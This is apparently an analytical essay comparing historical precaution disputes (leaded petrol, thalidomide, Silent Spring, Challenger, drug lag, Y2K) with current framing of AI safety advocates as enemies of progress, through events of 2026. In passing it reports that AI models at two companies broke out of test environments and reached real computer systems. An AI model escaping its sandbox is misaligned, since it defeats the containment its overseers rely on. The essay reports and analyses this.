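General Motors put leaded petrol on sale in 1923, after its researchers found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Scientists had already warned the company. Kovarik (2005), in *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster*, quotes a chemist who had worked with the compound for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the fuel.

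In May 1925 the surgeon general, who headed the U.S. Public Health Service, called a conference on tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive. The Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) contain the industry's full argument. Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, on which he said civilisation depended. He said that "not fears but facts" must decide the matter. The historians Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, argue that this made his opponents look like reactionaries who would hold back the country; Howard did not have to call them that himself. A *New York Times* editorial had drawn a similar contrast six months earlier, calling continued production the "scientific" view and the alternative "sentimental".

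Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, wanted Ethyl to prove its lead additive for petrol harmless before selling it, which is the strong form of the precautionary principle. Most of the public health experts disagreed and wanted proof of harm before a ban. Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of eminent scientists compared 252 drivers, garage hands and factory workers. After seven months the committee found "no good grounds" for prohibition, but it warned that longer exposure might cause slow damage that such a short study could not detect, and it urged the government to continue the research. Ethyl's own scientists did that research instead and reported no hazard. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the first American limit on lead in petrol to protect health, date it to December 1973 in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009).

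The officials overseeing the additive in 1925 had little power even before anyone portrayed them as sentimental. The surgeon general opened the conference by saying that no federal law let him control shipments of the additive, even if it proved harmful. The Bureau of Mines, which had tested exhaust fumes on animals, had given Ethyl the right to approve its papers before publication. Such restrictions also made it harder to find good investigators. Kovarik recounts that Henderson had turned down General Motors' offer to study the additive because he wanted more freedom than the company would allow.

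Frances Kelsey had much more power. She had just joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines Americans can buy, when the Merrell company applied in September 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide. The drug was already popular in Europe. By law, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected, and Kelsey kept objecting that the evidence of safety was inadequate. Merrell contacted the agency about 50 times and complained to her superiors. According to the *Washington Post* article that made her famous, she had put up with insinuations that she was unreasonable, a bureaucratic nitpicker and even stupid.

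Kelsey's superiors supported her. In late 1961, doctors connected thalidomide with severe birth defects. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that more than 2,500 German babies had them, compared with 17 in the United States. The American cases arose because Merrell had given the drug to doctors for trials. Kelsey did not foresee the birth defects. She worried first about poor data and then about nerve damage in adults, though she later asked what the drug might do in pregnancy. President Kennedy gave her a medal, and the FDA put her in charge of a new branch that supervised drug trials.

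The attacks on Rachel Carson were more personal. After *Silent Spring* (1962) described the damage pesticides did to wildlife, Robert White-Stevens, a spokesman for the chemical industry, said that following her teachings would return humanity to the "Dark Ages". A lawyer for the pesticide maker Velsicol suggested to her publisher that "sinister influences" wanted to reduce the West's food supply to communist levels. So critics accused her both of blocking progress and of serving a hidden cause. Yet Carson had written that she did not oppose all use of insecticides, only indiscriminate spraying by people who did not know what the chemicals did.

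In May 1963 President Kennedy's science advisers largely supported Carson. She had left government service in 1952, so she had no government post to lose, and she died in 1964. The government created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, and two years later the agency banned most uses of the insecticide DDT. The American ban left other countries free to use DDT against mosquitoes, though some critics still blame Carson for deaths from malaria. She fits Mazur's rule about sources poorly, since she wrote as a journalist and citizen and not from a research institution.

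The last of the four warnings came from engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. On the evening of 27 January 1986, they advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would stiffen in the cold, and recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch. A NASA manager said he was "appalled" by the advice, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people aboard.

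One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that NASA had expected them to prove the launch unsafe, when normally a contractor had to prove that it was safe. The engineers' evidence was also weaker than it could have been. They discussed only flights with seal damage, one of which had taken place in warm weather. When the presidential commission that investigated the disaster included the flights without damage, it found that seals had been damaged on all four flights launched below 65°F but on only three of the 20 launched in warmer weather.

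Colleagues shunned Boisjoly after he testified, and he left the company. Thiokol demoted another dissenter, Allan McDonald, but put him in charge of redesigning the seals after members of Congress threatened its contracts. NASA set up a new safety office, but the board that investigated the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia found that the agency's safety staff still lacked real independence.

Of the four, only Kelsey prevented most of the harm she was in a position to stop. The law let her withhold approval, and her superiors did not overrule her. NASA wanted Thiokol's approval for the launch too, but the engineers' managers could give it without the engineers' agreement. This suggests that a warner's legal and organisational position matters more than what opponents say, though four cases chosen for their outcomes can't prove it.

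### Four cases in which caution had a price

Kelsey's refusal also helped to pass a law whose harm economists still debate. From October 1962, American companies had to prove that a new drug worked, in addition to proving that it was safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that companies had introduced more than 40 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. He predicted what would have happened without the law from the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs, and he attributed almost all of the fall to the law. He concluded that patients lost far more by going without good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a tax of roughly 5 to 10 per cent on prescriptions.

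Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also happened in other countries, and that many of the missing drugs would have been of little value. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas addressed part of this objection in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain. The number of new drugs for a given amount of research fell in both countries, but about twice as far in the United States. If the comparison is sound, the law explains much, but not all, of the decline.

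William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, popularised the term "drug lag" for the years that Americans waited for medicines already on sale in Europe. Beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, were a leading example, and some patients probably died because of the delay. But the lag also protected Americans from one beta-blocker, practolol, which damaged the eyes and abdominal lining of some British patients before its maker withdrew it in the 1970s.

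The FDA eventually sped up, after patients with AIDS and cancer demanded earlier access and companies began in 1992 to pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers. A former FDA employee, writing in Asterisk, reports that the lag has gone and that the agency has recently been the fastest reviewer in the world. The fees helped the FDA answer the charge of obstruction, but they also made people suspect that it was serving the industry. In 2004 there was a scandal over Vioxx, a painkiller that caused heart attacks and strokes and on which the FDA had been slow to act. The share of Americans who thought the agency did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61 per cent in 2000 to 36 per cent in 2006.

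Critics of precaution cite nuclear power more often than any other case. They argue that fear, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, stopped Americans from building reactors and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner point out that the decline started before the accident. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled nine, mainly because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Hansen and Tickner also mention radioactive waste and the high price of nuclear electricity.

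This is a good answer to the claim that fear alone destroyed the industry. But Hansen and Tickner, who accuse their opponents of defining risk too narrowly, do not weigh the deaths caused by fossil fuel pollution. Germany's decision to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident allows a cleaner test, because the plants already existed. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that fossil fuels replaced much of the lost power and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. That is a lot of deaths to accept in order to avoid a small chance of an accident, and people who called the closure harmful had a strong case.

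The dispute over genetically modified crops is about whether they posed any danger. Hansen and Tickner listed them as unsettled. A passage from the 2013 *Late lessons* volume, quoted by the Nature Institute, describes signs of harm as only "just emerging" and bases its warning on weak standards of risk assessment like those that had failed with asbestos. The evidence since then has mostly gone against the warnings about food safety. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed hundreds of studies and found no sign that food from these crops was riskier than other food, but confirmed that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a serious farming problem.

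The most serious accusation concerns Golden Rice, which scientists engineered around 2000 to supply vitamin A, because vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children. In 2014 Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade because the rice was delayed. Their estimate depends on the rice having been ready for farmers. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that it was not, because the varieties then on trial yielded less than ordinary rice. The campaigners' share of the blame therefore depends partly on how soon breeders would have solved these problems without the opposition. Opponents did cause a later delay in the Philippines, which approved the rice in 2021. A court there revoked the permit in 2024 after campaigners and farmers petitioned against it.

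Programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the experts had invented the danger. As with other heeded warnings, the outcome looked the same whether the repairs had prevented failures or been unnecessary.

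Italy and Russia started late and spent little on fixing the year 2000 computer fault, yet they too had few failures, which suggests that the richest countries overspent. But Italy and Russia also depended less on computers and could use software that others had already corrected. Part of the spending was probably wasted, but the danger was real. Engineers could demonstrate the fault in advance by setting a computer's clock forward. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, a computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

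### How one refusal built an agency's reputation

Most overseers gain little from preventing a disaster. Kelsey's refusal is the main exception, and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter explains why in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of how the FDA came to dominate the drug industry. He told the Harvard Gazette (2010) that her refusal was the "most vivid event" in building the public's belief that the agency keeps people safe.

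In the summer of 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to strengthen drug regulation was failing in Congress. According to the Asterisk review of Carpenter's book, the staff of Kefauver's subcommittee leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*, which published it in July. Kelsey received her medal in August, and the bill became law in October. The FDA had helped to draft the bill and had allies ready to use the story. The story was true and showed Kelsey's good judgement, but without those allies it might have remained in the files.

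Carpenter argues that the agency then turned its reputation into power. It had legal power as a gatekeeper, since no company could sell a new drug without its approval. It also acquired what he calls conceptual power, the ability to decide what words such as "safety" and "efficacy" mean in practice. The FDA defined the phases of a drug trial and made randomised trials the normal standard of proof, and companies reorganised their research to fit these rules. This is close to cognitive legitimacy, which an institution has when people take it for granted. Drug companies kept complaining about delay, but for two decades this did the agency little damage.

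It is harder to show that the reputation attracted staff. The best direct evidence is a US Civil Service recruitment poster that invoked Kelsey's refusal, described in a caption in the FDA's photograph collection. Recruiters evidently thought her example would appeal to applicants, but the poster doesn't show whether anyone applied because of it. According to a review in Jotwell, Carpenter also maintains that Kelsey's rigour and tenacity were not unusual at the FDA. If so, the reputation was at least as much a result of having good staff as a cause of it.

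There is more evidence that people left the FDA when its standing fell. Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that many talented people left after George W. Bush's administration appointed officials hostile to regulation. More recently, according to Asterisk, the agency lost an estimated 15 per cent of its employees to staff cuts under political leaders who distrusted them, and others resigned. These departures resulted from political control, dismissals and loss of esteem together, so they can't show the effect of a bad reputation alone.

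### How far the comparison with AI goes

This history doesn't show how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. By 1925, doctors had known for centuries what lead does to the body, and Thiokol's engineers had seen seal damage from earlier flights. Nobody has comparable records of an AI catastrophe. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues compare the current arguments with those over the drug lag and nuclear power. They also warn of an "analogy trap", in which officials fit AI into categories made for older technologies. For example, a drug stays the same compound after approval, but a developer can change an AI model every few weeks.

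The cases are more useful for judging how much harm a particular precaution would do. Hansen and Tickner observe that the false alarms over saccharin and food irradiation did little damage because people had alternatives, such as other sweeteners and better hygiene. Similarly, when an evaluator delays one AI model, customers can usually keep using the previous one. A halt to all development would leave them without any newer model, so its advocates need stronger evidence than the evaluator does.

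Some overseers also found an option between approval and prohibition. In the 1970s, scientists discovered that nitrites in bacon can form substances that cause cancer, but nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. The US Department of Agriculture let producers keep using nitrites, but in 1978 it told them to use less and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound. It also helped factories that had trouble complying. Within a year after it began monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the harmful substances. An evaluator who reports a flaw together with a workable fix is similarly hard to call an enemy of the product.

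But American evaluators of AI have less power than Kelsey had. Their legal position is closer to that of the surgeon general in 1925, who could investigate and publish but could not stop a sale. They may also find it harder to prove afterwards that they were right. Americans learned what Kelsey had spared them by seeing what the drug did in Germany, where it had been sold. Developers often release a model in much of the world at once, so if an evaluator persuades one to hold back a dangerous model, there may be no country where people can see its effects.

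## How safety advocates are described in speeches, manifestos and posts

When Frank Howard defended leaded petrol in 1925, he made his opponents look like reactionaries without labelling them. Many people who write about AI do the same, so counting words like "doomer" would miss much of how they portray their opponents. Several researchers have therefore coded whole arguments. Two of their studies include a text whose author names his enemies outright.

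### Andreessen's enemies

Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. In it he lists enemies, which he says are bad ideas, not bad people. "Our enemy is the Precautionary Principle," he writes, arguing that it would have prevented almost all progress since people first used fire. He also describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology, under names that include "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management".

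Trust and safety and risk management are ordinary company departments, whose staff remove fraud from websites or estimate how much a bank could lose. Andreessen describes them as part of the same campaign as people who predict extinction.

Andreessen also writes that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". This is the most extreme form of the argument that delay is harmful, but he doesn't estimate how many people would die or account for the lives that caution might save.

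In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen sorted people who warn about AI by motive, using an old distinction from the economics of regulation between Baptists and bootleggers. When the United States banned alcohol, Baptists supported the ban because they believed in it, and bootleggers profited from it. Andreessen argued that the bootleggers usually win. The distinction is useful, but it leaves little room for people who are both sincere and right about AI's risks.

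*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares the manifesto with one text from each of two rival camps. One is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity. The other is from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on present harms such as surveillance and bias. The comparison covers what future the writers of each text expect, whom they count as winners and losers, what role they give to science, and how much choice they think people have.

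They found that the manifesto presents entrepreneurs and engineers as driving progress, regulators and sceptics as standing in the way, and caution as irrational or ideological. But all three texts present the future as fixed apart from their own remedy, which makes anyone who opposes that remedy an obstacle. MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments agree on an off switch, Andreessen expects abundance unless governments interfere, and DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities take control. Because the comparison uses only one text from each camp, it can't show how common this pattern is.

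### What the coding finds

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, used a larger set. From his list of 19 powerful AI executives and investors, he picked the seven who had written most about technology and society, and took two texts by each, dated from 2017 to 2025. He then coded individual sentences. Some codes mark excessive trust in technology, such as a promise of utopia, and others mark how a writer responds to a concern. Two of the response codes come close to the obstructionist label. "Dismissal" means rejecting a concern as ignorance or fear-mongering, and "deflection" includes attacking the critic.

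Pérez-Urbina weighted the codes and counted them per 1,000 words, which gave each text a score for trust in technology and a score against it. The difference between the scores is the text's "adherence", and the smaller score divided by their sum is its "balance". For example, a text that scores 10 for and 5 against has an adherence of 5 and a balance of 5/15, or 0.33. A text with equal scores has a balance of 0.5.

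The executives differed widely. Andreessen's two essays were extremely one-sided, while a 2023 text by Dario Amodei of Anthropic was among the most critical of technology. In ten of the 14 texts, the writer promised a near-utopia and presented technology as the main or inevitable source of progress. Pérez-Urbina argues that this combination makes it easy to dismiss calls for caution as "anti-progress". The writers acknowledged risks in 13 texts, but always went on to justify, manage or solve them in a way that favoured technology. Andreessen acknowledged no concerns in the remaining text, his manifesto.

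That result is less damning than it sounds, because a proposed technical fix raises the pro-technology score as much as a flat dismissal does, and a reasoned refutation raises it as much as a change of subject. A safety researcher who described a danger and then proposed a technical test for it would gain points for techno-supremacy.

Pérez-Urbina also reports that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most authors came to express more trust in technology and the extremes moved further apart. Four of the five texts that did most to marginalise concerns date from after the release, but this is little evidence of a change, because ten of the 14 texts do too. Five texts drawn at random would include at least four recent ones more than half the time.

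Only two of the authors, the investor Vinod Khosla and Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, have one text from before ChatGPT and one from after. Both moved in the direction Pérez-Urbina describes. However, Pichai's 2020 text was an argument for regulating AI, while his 2025 text came from a summit about a "golden age of innovation". Pérez-Urbina warns that the occasion and the audience can explain such differences. The shift may well be real, but this is weak evidence for it.

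Executives polish their essays, so it helps to compare them with conversation. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. Two AI models extracted each guest's conclusions about the risks of AI and the premises behind them, and a third combined the results. When two people checked 200 of these chains of reasoning, neither had reservations about 196. The models then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones by other guests and looked for the premises on which the two sides disagreed.

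About 40 per cent of the root disagreements were over cause and effect, 26 per cent over forecasts, 19 per cent over present facts and 11 per cent over values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a failure.

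If these guests are typical, calling pessimists enemies of progress misdescribes the dispute. Someone who expects failures to be permanent can want AI developed more slowly and still want all its possible benefits. But podcast guests may not be typical, since they have hours to explain themselves. Koçak and colleagues also analysed only what people said, so they can't rule out hidden motives. They warn that a dispute about forecasts could become one about identity, which would be harder to settle with evidence.

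*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) has by far the largest collection of material, with 371,312 newspaper articles, 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, and 57 interviews held in 2021 and 2023 with people who work in AI. The study used a statistical model to find topics in the articles and posts. Whether to slow AI down or speed it up was one of the three main debates it identified. Interviewees who took up moral questions mostly stressed either the benefits or the risks. One said that when he hears words like "catastrophic" he will "switch off completely". A government offered another interviewee's company a project to automate decisions about university scholarships. He thought it was a very bad idea and blocked it, which was obstruction but also what a good overseer does.

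Anthis and colleagues suggest that warnings can backfire. As people repeat the message that superintelligence is coming and therefore needs strict rules, the call for rules gets lost, and the prediction excites investors. They point out that Sam Altman has called Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI slowed, critical to the decision to start OpenAI. If this happens often, some advocates of precaution have sped up AI development.

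However, Anthis and colleagues did not measure whether frames affect outcomes, and none of the four studies measured what readers came to believe. A speaker can often repeat a label to people who already agree with it or who ignore it. The studies also mostly miss short posts, where insults are most common. Pérez-Urbina excluded texts of under 750 words, and Anthis and colleagues' Twitter data end in April 2023.

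### From Sacramento to Paris

In 2024 these frames became part of the fight over California's SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors from 2026. The bill would therefore have given independent overseers a legal role they lacked.

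Opponents, including Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator, warned that developers could go to prison. They based the warning on a clause that made it perjury to lie to the state about a safety plan, so an honest developer could not have been imprisoned under it, even if their model caused harm. Legislators removed the clause in August 2024.

Other objections had more substance. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that companies would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, if they could be held liable for what other people did with them. Academic researchers depend on such models. Li had an interest too, since Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company. Legislators partly met her objection by shifting responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model.

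Opponents also questioned advocates' motives. Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, and he had helped found a company that tested AI systems. Critics said the company could profit from the law. Hendrycks responded by giving up his shares.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but he did not call its supporters alarmists. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and objected that rules for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. It is hard to tell how much the labels contributed to the veto, because Newsom had other reasons for it. Google, Meta and OpenAI had lobbied against the bill, and several Democratic members of Congress had opposed it.

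The Trump administration then treated safety as the wrong subject. In January 2025 President Trump replaced his predecessor's order on AI safety with one titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". In February Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He also said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", and that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

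The way Vance framed AI safety in his speech left overseers as little room as David Sacks's framing did at Davos a year later. Three days after the speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, saying the new name reflected a focus on crime and national security. In June the American government also removed "safety" from the name of its testing centre. Testers in both countries kept working under the new names.

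### September 2026

The frames spread furthest after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving. That summer, both companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), Coxon wrote that both companies were racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

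Some of Coxon's colleagues backed him. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI act as intended, said Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Within days Amodei published a call for a slower pace, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Amodei as saying he agrees with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and notes that Amodei still planned to keep building.

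On 14 September Trump replied on Truth Social, "I am the Hoax Buster," according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax, and compared the warnings to those about climate change. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation.

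Calling AI risk a "hoax" is a stronger accusation than calling someone a "doomer", because it implies that someone is lying rather than honestly mistaken. In ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), Trump calls efforts to limit AI part of a conspiracy and describes himself as a sufficient guardrail. That would leave no role for an independent overseer, however accurate its findings. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), however, describes a quiet split in his administration over whether to rein AI in.

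### Who wrote the posts

Many other people joined in. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) gives the most detailed account of them. Tyler Johnston collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism, the movement whose donors have funded much work on AI safety, is a "doomer cult". Others connected AI safety with the "woke left", criticised the evaluator METR, or argued that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time but became much more common just after Coxon resigned. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay drew attention to METR.

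Johnston found that much of the material came from an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the AI industry or the White House. They included Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and the political groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. The White House shared a post from a Pentagon account saying that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism".

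The funding behind some of this is public. When Leading the Future started in August 2025, it announced more than $100 million in commitments from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour rules for AI. Johnston acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI and deserve the same scepticism.

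Johnston is a party to the dispute. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns to hold AI companies to account, and OpenAI subpoenaed the group in 2025. He used AI tools and keyword searches to find hostile posts and the accounts that wrote them, so his collection can show what those accounts said but not what share of all posts about AI they wrote. Posts of every kind probably increased that week, and hostile ones would have increased with them even if nobody had planned them. Johnston also counts the claim that liability law can substitute for regulation as an attack, although it is a policy argument.

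His evidence supports the claim that people with a financial or political stake pushed these messages hard, but it is much weaker evidence that they coordinated. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known ties to the industry, and by a few on the left who dismiss fears about AI as industry hype. The interest account explains the lobby groups, while system justification or plain partisanship may explain the others. The timing doesn't help us choose between the interest account and system justification, because both predict a surge in September, when new rules suddenly seemed possible and the existing order seemed under threat.

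### The critics' case

An industry-funded account can still repeat a good argument. Several writers also criticised the safety movement that autumn in much more detail than a post allows, though they disagree about what should happen instead.

In *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* (September 2026), Matthew Petti of the libertarian magazine Reason argues that the movement would leave a dangerous technology in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly. If governments ban research outside a few approved companies, he writes, the public will understand AI less well and lack the tools to defend itself. Such a ban would also be a serious problem for independent oversight, because outside researchers can study an open model without permission but a closed one only on its owner's terms. A licensing system that left only three developers would make evaluators depend on them even more.

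Petti's evidence about what the movement wants is weaker. He takes its clearest vision from *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by the AI Futures Project. In one, the American government consolidates the AI companies and a benevolent AI ends up running a world government, but the project said that this ending was not a recommendation. A law can also require tests without banning anyone's research.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a more moderate case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving fast, but they expect its effects to arrive only as quickly as people and organisations can change. They want institutions to reform, and they think resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, is the defence governments have neglected most. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2025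 that keeping AI in few hands creates single points of failure. Their position leaves evaluators plenty to do, because a society can't prepare for a model's dangers without knowing what the model can do, but it gives much less support to a halt.

The disagreement is partly about speed. If institutions set the pace of change, there is time to see harms and respond to them, as Wildavsky recommended. But if AI systems can soon do most of the work of improving AI, a developer could be far ahead before any institution adapts.

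The psychologist Steven Pinker denies that the catastrophe is likely. He argues that intelligence is not a quantity of power that can grow into omniscience. Any intelligent system solves some problems better than others, and it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting, which takes time. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he also wrote that engineers routinely build safety into their products. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, separates this ordinary safety work from predictions of doom, a distinction that an evaluator could readily accept.

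Scott Alexander, a blogger and psychiatrist who helped write *AI 2027*, answered an earlier version of this argument in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He argues that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more intelligent than the last in the everyday sense, and that nobody has given a good reason why improvement should stop just short of human ability. He says he needs no theory of omniscience to argue this. Alexander also notes that Pinker had doubted since 2019 that the models would get much better, and that in 2023 Pinker wrote that they could not work out that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon. By October 2026, Alexander points out, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

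Alexander has clearly been the better forecaster of how capable the models would become. Pinker's point about experiments holds up better, because a new weapon or factory needs trials in the physical world, unlike a proof, which needs only thought. But the test systems that broke out in the summer of 2026 count against his confidence in ordinary engineering. He also makes *AI 2027* sound more reckless than it is when he writes that its most likely year is six weeks away. *AI 2027* named 2027 as the most likely year for AI to match people at most mental work, and the passage he quotes puts the extinction in mid-2030.

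Unlike Trump, the political scientist David Karpf thinks the people who warn about AI are sincere. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), he calls them ideologues. He writes that nearly all of them belong to the rationalist community, which he compares to Scientology in Hollywood, and that they have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. If he is right, agreement among a hundred insiders may be little stronger evidence than the opinion of one. Karpf adds that the people who warn trust industry leaders to regulate themselves, and that those leaders will break any promise that becomes inconvenient. Yet he also wants to slow AI down, through local fights against data centres, partly because he expects no sensible rules from the Trump administration.

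Alexander (2026) partly answers his point about shared beliefs in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a reply to people who think that companies warn about AI to raise their share prices or capture their regulators. Alexander notes that academics with no company affiliation are also worried, citing a survey of AI researchers, and that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much to invent modern AI, became alarmed without being part of a leading AI company's sales effort. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Alexander also shows that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

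This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears to sell a product. It is weaker evidence about the policies he proposes now, because a sincere person can still prefer the rule that suits his company. The fight over SB 1047 is better evidence about those policies. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, but they should have welcomed it if large developers saw safety rules mainly as a way to shut out small rivals. Anthropic was lukewarm until legislators amended the bill, and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

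*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out step by step the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The complaint's premises are that such talk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that it increases investment. They suggest that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, but their objection is easy to check, because critics would need to show that the warnings caused the investment. Altman's remark about Yudkowsky is a little evidence that they did.

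The digital rights group Fight for the Future distrusts the companies but believes their warning. In its *Statement* (2026), issued on the day of Trump's posts, its director, Evan Greer, says that nobody should let "self-interested billionaires" write the rules, but that people should believe them when they call their technology dangerous. She wants strict regulation that neither undermines open models nor entrenches the largest companies, and she wants lawmakers to listen to independent experts.

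### Names for the other side

Safety advocates and critics of the industry also label their opponents. The title of Greer's statement refers to "AI bros". Johnston calls the industry's political organisations "front groups" and one of them "dark-money", meaning it does not disclose its donors. Alexander calls Pinker's writing on AI "dishonorable" and jokes that he proposed a debate only because California law forbids him to challenge Pinker to a duel. Even Pérez-Urbina, who set out to make the analysis of texts more rigorous, compares trust in technology to a contagious disease that "infects" well-intentioned people.

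"Accelerationist" is a milder case, because many of the people it describes chose the label. But like "doomer", it can mislead when a speaker applies it to everyone who opposes a particular bill. Fei-Fei Li, for example, was worried about open models, which did not make her an accelerationist.

These labels need the same test as the obstructionist ones. "Industry-funded" is accurate for Leading the Future, whose donors are public, but would be unfair to the commentators in Johnston's collection who have no known ties to any company.

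## Experiments on how people judge those who warn

Researchers test whether an audience believes speeches and posts by describing the same kind of person in different ways to randomly chosen groups and comparing the reactions. Collecting the speeches and posts can't show this. Psychologists have run such experiments on how people judge feminists, environmentalists, climate scientists and employees who refuse to do something they think is wrong. The feminists and environmentalists are fair stand-ins for people who want AI halted, and the employees for a developer's safety staff. An outside evaluator has no close counterpart in these experiments.

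Many effects below are given as Cohen's d, the difference between two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With two separate groups and a d of 0.2, a random person from the higher-rating group gives a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 56 per cent of the time. With a d of 0.8, this rises to about 71 per cent.

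### Agreeing with the cause but avoiding the campaigner

In 2013, Nadia Bashir and four colleagues published five studies and three pilots on why people who see the need for social change often fail to support it. Jarrett (2014) describes the work in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists*. In the pilots, Canadian students and Americans recruited online described typical feminists and environmentalists as militant and eccentric, among other things.

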